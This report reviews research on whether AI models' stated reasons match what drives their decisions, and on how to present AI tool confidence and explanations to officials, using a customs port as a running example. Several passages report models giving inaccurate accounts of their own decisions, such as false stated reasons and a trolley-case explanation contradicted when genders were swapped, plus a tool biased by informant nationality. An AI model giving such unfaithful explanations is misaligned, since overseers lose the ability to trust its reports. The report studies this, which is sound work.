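Users often ask for something more specific than an explanation, such as the most important factor or a weight for each factor. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested both requests on four small models, including GPT-5-mini, with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two options, such as drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's past choices and used it to work out which attribute contributed most to each new choice.

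The regressions predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the regression's only 61.0% of the time. When each model scored all four attributes in a new session, the top-scoring attribute matched 61.3% of the time. The scores were more consistent across repeated runs than the named attributes, but no more accurate, so getting the same table of weights twice is not evidence that the weights are right.

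Mismatches were more common when two attributes had contributed almost equally (42%) than when one had clearly contributed most (11%). Because the regression only estimates how the model chooses, Freedman and Toni also took the 314 cases in three of the settings where the two methods disagreed, and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the regression identified changed 59.2% of the choices, while removing the one the model named changed 36.0%. The named attributes often had some influence, but usually less than the ones the regression identified.

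Models can also give false reasons. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models answer questions by choosing among short profiles, then asked them what a rejected profile lacked. When a model named a specific missing fact, the profile contained that fact about 32% of the time. An officer can catch this kind of error by reading the file.

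Where the complaint was true, Rastogi added the missing fact to the profile and asked again. In the first group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length. When only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the relevant one about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. But the difference was not significant with three other models, or with six profiles instead of four. This is weak evidence that stated reasons matter, and it comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

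### Where self-reports are accurate

Tests that look for omissions can make explanations seem worse than they are. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that tests based on planted hints or reasoning errors will become less informative as models get better at ignoring the hints and avoiding the errors. The paper instead asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

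They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

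If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. They were also more useful than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one test, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

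These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. A factor that shifts loan approvals by 3.7 points changes few decisions, so an explanation that omits it can still predict most decisions. The port could reasonably use the tool's explanations to anticipate how it will treat similar statements, but not to show that nationality has no effect.

Training can improve self-reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had randomly chosen weights for five attributes of the options. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked for the weights in a separate session, the model's answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices implied. Answers from GPT-4o without this training correlated at only 0.10, so common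 sense doesn't explain the result.

When the researchers then trained the model on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, the correlation rose to 0.74. For new characters whose preferences it had not learned in training, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The researchers don't claim that the model finds the answer by introspection, and they tested only choices that involve weighing attributes. GPT-4o is now an old model.

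Cheah and colleagues found that a model's ability to detect an influence on its answer is separate from its ability to disclose it. They trained two open eight-billion-parameter models to predict whether an inserted phrase had changed their answer. The models learned to do this but still did poorly at mentioning those phrases in their explanations. Rewarding them for mentioning a phrase only when it had changed the answer raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as much as 0.66.

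The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly to new kinds of influence. After training on random phrases, one of the two models became slightly better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, and the other did not. Even if a supplier says it has trained a tool to give honest reasons, the port should test the factors it cares about.

### Citations, removed passages and internal states

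The port can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the tool's own account of its reasons.

| Method | What it shows | Access needed | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing a source passage | Whether the passage supports the claim | The source documents | Anyone can check the support, but this doesn't test influence |
| Removing a passage and rerunning | Whether the answer depends on the passage | Permission to change the input and rerun the tool | It measures influence directly, though it can miss repeated information |
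| Changing an internal state | Whether that part of the model affects the answer | The model's internal workings | It has worked on narrow questions, mostly in open models |
| Describing an internal state in words | What the state may represent | The model's internal workings and extra software | A description needs a separate test of its accuracy |

Citations let an analyst check a claim against the original document. McMahon also wants tools to mark any text taken directly from a source, for example with quotation marks. But a cited passage can support a claim without being what led the tool to make it. Suppose the tool concludes that a shipper is a front company and cites a page of the company register showing that the shipper has no premises. The page may be genuine and relevant even if the tool reached its conclusion because of an informant's letter elsewhere in the file.

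An officer who then treats the letter as independent support for the conclusion would count it twice, the same risk as with the informant's tip earlier. Rastogi's review describes separate tools for these two questions. ALCE scores whether cited passages support a statement, and ContextCite traces which parts of the input the model used.

**Removing passages** would show how much the answer depends on the letter. Suppose the tool answers "front company" in 18 of 20 runs with the full file, in 17 of 20 without the register page, and in 6 of 20 without the letter. The answer then depends heavily on the letter and hardly at all on the cited register page. The officer should also remove an irrelevant passage of similar length, because any edit can change a model's answer. In one of Rastogi's comparisons, even an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had criticised than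 in one it hadn't mentioned.

Removing a passage can fail to reveal its influence if the file contains the same information elsewhere, just as leaving out one of two identical columns made both look unimportant in an earlier section. If an email repeats the letter, removing either one may change nothing. To detect the influence, the officer would have to remove both together, and a file with 20 passages has 190 possible pairs. Grouping the passages by subject or origin first is more practical than testing every pair.

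A model's **internal states** offer more direct evidence to anyone with access to them. In activation patching, researchers copy part of a model's internal activity from one input into its processing of another and check whether the output changes. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model completing "Paris is the capital of". If copying activity from the same sentence about Rome changes the answer from France to Italy, that activity carries information about the country. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, earlier researchers used models' internal representations of demographic groups to confirm that these representations can cause biased hiring decisions.

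Natural language autoencoders describe a model's internal activity in words. These descriptions are easier to read but need more checking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of a description saying that a model is deciding to soften bad news, and notes that it could be highly plausible yet unfaithful to the model's internal activity. The paper proposes using the description to predict how the model will behave after someone changes its internal state, and giving the description credit for each correct prediction. Most buyers of commercial tools can't run this test because suppliers rarely give them access to the model's internal state.

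### When the argument is good but the explanation is unfaithful

An officer can use a good argument from the tool even if it isn't why the tool gave its answer, because the argument's strength depends on its facts and logic. If the tool recommends a search because the declared weight doesn't match the weighbridge record, the officer can check both figures and decide whether the difference justifies a search. The recommendation itself shouldn't add much to the case for a search, because the tool might have written an equally convincing argument against one. The officer can quickly check this by asking the tool for that argument.

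A lender can't rely on a good argument in this way, because Regulation B requires the factors that it actually considered.

A good argument also doesn't reveal the tool's biases. In 27 of the 100 pairs in the port's test, the tool recommended a search when the informant was from country A but not when the informant was from country B. Every argument for a search could be sound, and an officer who reviewed them one by one might approve them all. But the officer wouldn't see the equally sound arguments for acting on statements from country B informants, because the tool didn't write them. Only comparing many pairs can show that those arguments are missing.

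## Reporting the numbers to a decision-maker

A decision-maker can misread a sound figure, ignore it or trust it too much. In experiments, researchers have varied the information shown with an AI tool's advice and recorded what people decided. Confidence figures often changed how much people relied on the tool, but much less often improved their decisions.

### Showing the tool's confidence

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an experiment in which 72 paid online workers predicted whether people in 1994 US census records earned more than $50,000. After each prediction, workers chose between their own answer and a model's. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. These workers chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was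 above 80%. The others chose it about equally often at every level of confidence.

However, seeing the model's confidence did not make the final answers more accurate. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model. They did worse than the model even when its confidence was low, so doubting it didn't lead them to better answers. With only nine workers in each of eight groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement. A confidence figure should be more useful at the port, where an officer who doubts the tool can open the container.

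*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports more encouraging results when people and the AI were about equally good at a task. In judging whether beer reviews were positive, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence 89%. Every group with AI help saw the confidence figure, so the improvement may have come from the recommendation alone.

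Of the 90 participants who mentioned using the figure, 24 described a cut-off of their own, usually between 80% and 100%, above which they tended to accept the AI's answer. A reader with a cut-off of 80% would trust the port's tool when it gives a score of 0.85, although only 60% of past consignments with such scores contained contraband.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped, using beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions, with about 100 people in each group. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave a short written argument for the law questions. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy compared with showing confidence alone.

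This overall result combined two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer tended to help when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it made people less accurate on beer reviews and law questions but more accurate on book reviews. The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were more obvious, so people learned to rely on it less.

People also liked explanations that didn't improve their decisions. One group in the beer-review task saw highlights that a researcher had chosen, including evidence for the other answer when the AI was unsure. Of this group, 70% called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The port therefore can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out whether explanations improve decisions.

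A model simple enough to read isn't necessarily safer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its inputs and predictions. People who saw a formula with just two features were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped.

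The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because its formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. They probably had too much information, since the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula also corrected errors better in an experiment where they made their own estimates first.

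The port could copy both measures by flagging unusual consignments and having officers record their own view before they see the score. But these results don't show that readable models are useless. The researchers who found the asthma error in the pneumonia model were experts examining its rules, whereas the people in this study were making a series of quick estimates.

Three studies from 2026 also found little benefit from explanations. In one, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by always accepting its answers. The study's test statistics imply that only about 27 people took part.

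In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that explaining either the AI's answer or its uncertainty did not change how confident people were in their decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people making parole decisions agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations about fairness and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

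### What readers infer from a language model's wording

Readers may judge whether a language model's answer is right by the fluent explanation that often comes with it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be correct. Confidence figures calculated from the models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing.

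Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers responded sensibly when the answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". In the subset of responses where this wording matched the model's token probabilities, readers' confidence was better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers more reliably.

In the multiple-choice experiments, however, matching the wording did not help participants, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subject, choose more correct answers. Overall, when they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income experiment, knowing when to doubt the model did not help people find a better answer.

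These models are old, but people may well judge newer models' explanations the same way, so the port should keep the tool's prose short and add a measured success rate. If its company-records tool rates a claim at 90%, the officer could write, "Of 50 earlier claims with this rating, 35 proved correct."

### Showing results from other analyses

An AI analyst's report can also mislead by presenting one defensible result without the others. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing alternatives would help. The 48 participants were novice analysts who knew some statistics but lacked the expertise to produce the alternative analyses themselves. Each examined whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether size affects who wins fights between capuchin monkeys.

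For one question, participants saw a single analysis that gave the highest or lowest result in the set. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses in a specification curve. The researchers measured how far the extreme result moved each person's belief:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Suppose an officer thinks first-time shippers have 1.1 times the usual odds of carrying contraband. The tool reports 1.7, and the officer settles on 1.4. The weight is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so the officer has moved halfway towards the tool's result.

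Seeing the alternatives reduced the weight people gave the extreme result by 0.28 (interval 0.15 to 0.41). Their final beliefs also tended to be closer to the middle of the available results, though the evidence for this was weaker. They spent over two minutes longer on the task and found it more demanding.

However, the range of values they considered plausible was only slightly wider than when they saw a single result, even though the alternatives included both positive and negative effects. An analyst who shows several results should therefore say in words that the results conflict.

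Participants seldom thought of alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific variable or model, so giving readers the tool's code is unlikely to have the same effect as showing them other results. Three analyses may be enough, since the study found no clear advantage in showing nine. For first-time shippers, the port could show the lowest, middle and highest estimates and explain that adjusting for route accounts for most of the difference.

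The study probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because the single result was always extreme. It also used analyses designed by human experts, while an AI agent might produce some invalid ones.

### Choosing a format

None of these experiments directly compared the five formats below, so the last column is partly a matter of judgement.

| Format | Example | Evidence | Most useful for |
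|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "60%" | Some people set their own cut-offs | Comparing a risk with a cost threshold |
| Verbal term | "Likely" | Readers respond to graded wording | Readers who know the official scale |
| Frequency | "60 of 100 similar past cases" | It shifted reliance towards high-confidence cases but did not improve accuracy | Readers without statistical training |
| Interval | "About 50% to 69%" | None of these experiments tested one | Deciding whether to collect more data |
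| Abstention | "No score; refer to an officer" | Only indirect evidence | Cases that someone can check another way |

Zhang and colleagues used frequencies because earlier work suggested that people understand them better than probabilities, but did not test frequencies against percentages. A frequency also refers to actual past cases, so a reader can ask whether those cases resemble the new one.

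A verbal term is quick to read but less precise than a number. On the scale in Directive 203, 60% is "likely", but the interval from 50% to 69% also includes part of "roughly even chance". Printing the number beside the term avoids this ambiguity. The interval also shows how much data there is, since six finds in 10 cases would give a much wider one.

Abstention helps only if the person who takes over can do better than the tool. In the income experiment, people were less accurate than the model even when its confidence was low, so giving them those cases would have made the results worse. Bansal and colleagues tried a milder approach, showing people evidence for the AI's second most likely answer when its confidence was below a threshold. People agreed with the AI less often then, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. The port has a better reason to let its tool abstain,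 because inspectors can find out what a container holds.

Most of this evidence comes from online workers and novices. The CETaS exercise involved senior officials but did not measure whether any format improved their decisions.

### Layers of detail

The CETaS study recommends presenting information in layers, with a main assessment that makes sense to someone without technical knowledge and details of the system's performance and limitations available on request, for example in an annex. One official whom Hughes and colleagues interviewed considered a report a failure if readers needed any skill to interpret it. The study also recommends making a technical expert available for questions.

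Another official warned that describing a tool at length might lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and discard other sources. Participants generally thought that most final reports need only say that analysts used AI, because the analysts are responsible for accounting for its limitations.

An annex available on request is reasonable when AI had a minor role, such as helping to check a source. But a limitation that could change the decision belongs in the main assessment, since the reader may never ask for the annex. For example, if the port's tool has no record on a new route, the officer needs to know that before acting on its score.

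### Rewriting one output

Suppose the port's tool gives this result for consignment 2,860: "Confidence 85%, p under 0.001, top factor: port of origin." An analyst could rewrite it as follows:

> Consignment 2,860 is likely to contain contraband. Inspectors found contraband in 60 of 100 past consignments with similar scores (95% interval: about 50% to 69%). This rate is a good guide only if the consignment resembles those 100 and smuggling methods have not changed. Port of origin contributed most to the tool's score, but this does not show that the port causes smuggling or that changing it would lower the risk. We have low confidence in this assessment because it rests on the tool alone, with no supporting document or informant.

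**The frequency** replaces the 85% score because the port's reliability table shows that scores this high overstate the risk. An officer who believed the 85% figure would order a full unloading, which is worthwhile only if the risk is above 70%. The entire interval from 50% to 69% is below that threshold, but opening a container is worthwhile above 4%, so the officer should open the container but not unload it.

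The interval describes the rate among consignments with similar scores, not the range of possible risks for this one. If the port has enough past cases from the same route, it should check whether their rate differs. The word "found" is needed because inspectors may have missed some contraband.

**The conditions** show the reader when to stop relying on the past rate. The analyst should make them more specific by giving the dates of the 100 inspections and naming any routes or cargo types the inspections didn't cover.

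The analyst drops the p-value because the output doesn't identify its null hypothesis. The p-value might come from a test of whether the tool ranks consignments better than chance, or of whether the tool uses port of origin. Either way, a reader could easily mistake it for the probability that the consignment is clean.

**The top factor** stays because it can help an officer avoid counting the same evidence twice, as in the earlier example of the informant's tip. The analyst removes the suggestion that port of origin explains the smuggling. If the reader only has to decide whether to open the container, the whole paragraph could move to the annex.

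The analyst's confidence goes in a separate sentence, as Directive 203 requires. If a reliable informant independently reported the same consignment, both confidence and likelihood might rise. If the analyst discovered that inspectors had recorded many of the 100 results incorrectly, confidence would fall even before anyone could calculate a new rate.

The annex should contain the reliability table with the number of cases in each band, the model version, the date of the last check, and the importance measure with its settings. It can also include p-values for general claims about the tool or shippers, if each comes with its null hypothesis and the size of the effect.

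The port can test the new format on its own officers before adopting it. It could give them past consignments whose contents it already knows, showing half the officers the original output and the other half the rewritten statement. It could then compare the cost of the two groups' decisions. The test should include many high-scoring consignments that turned out to be clean, because an average over mostly correct scores could hide the harm from trusting the incorrect ones.
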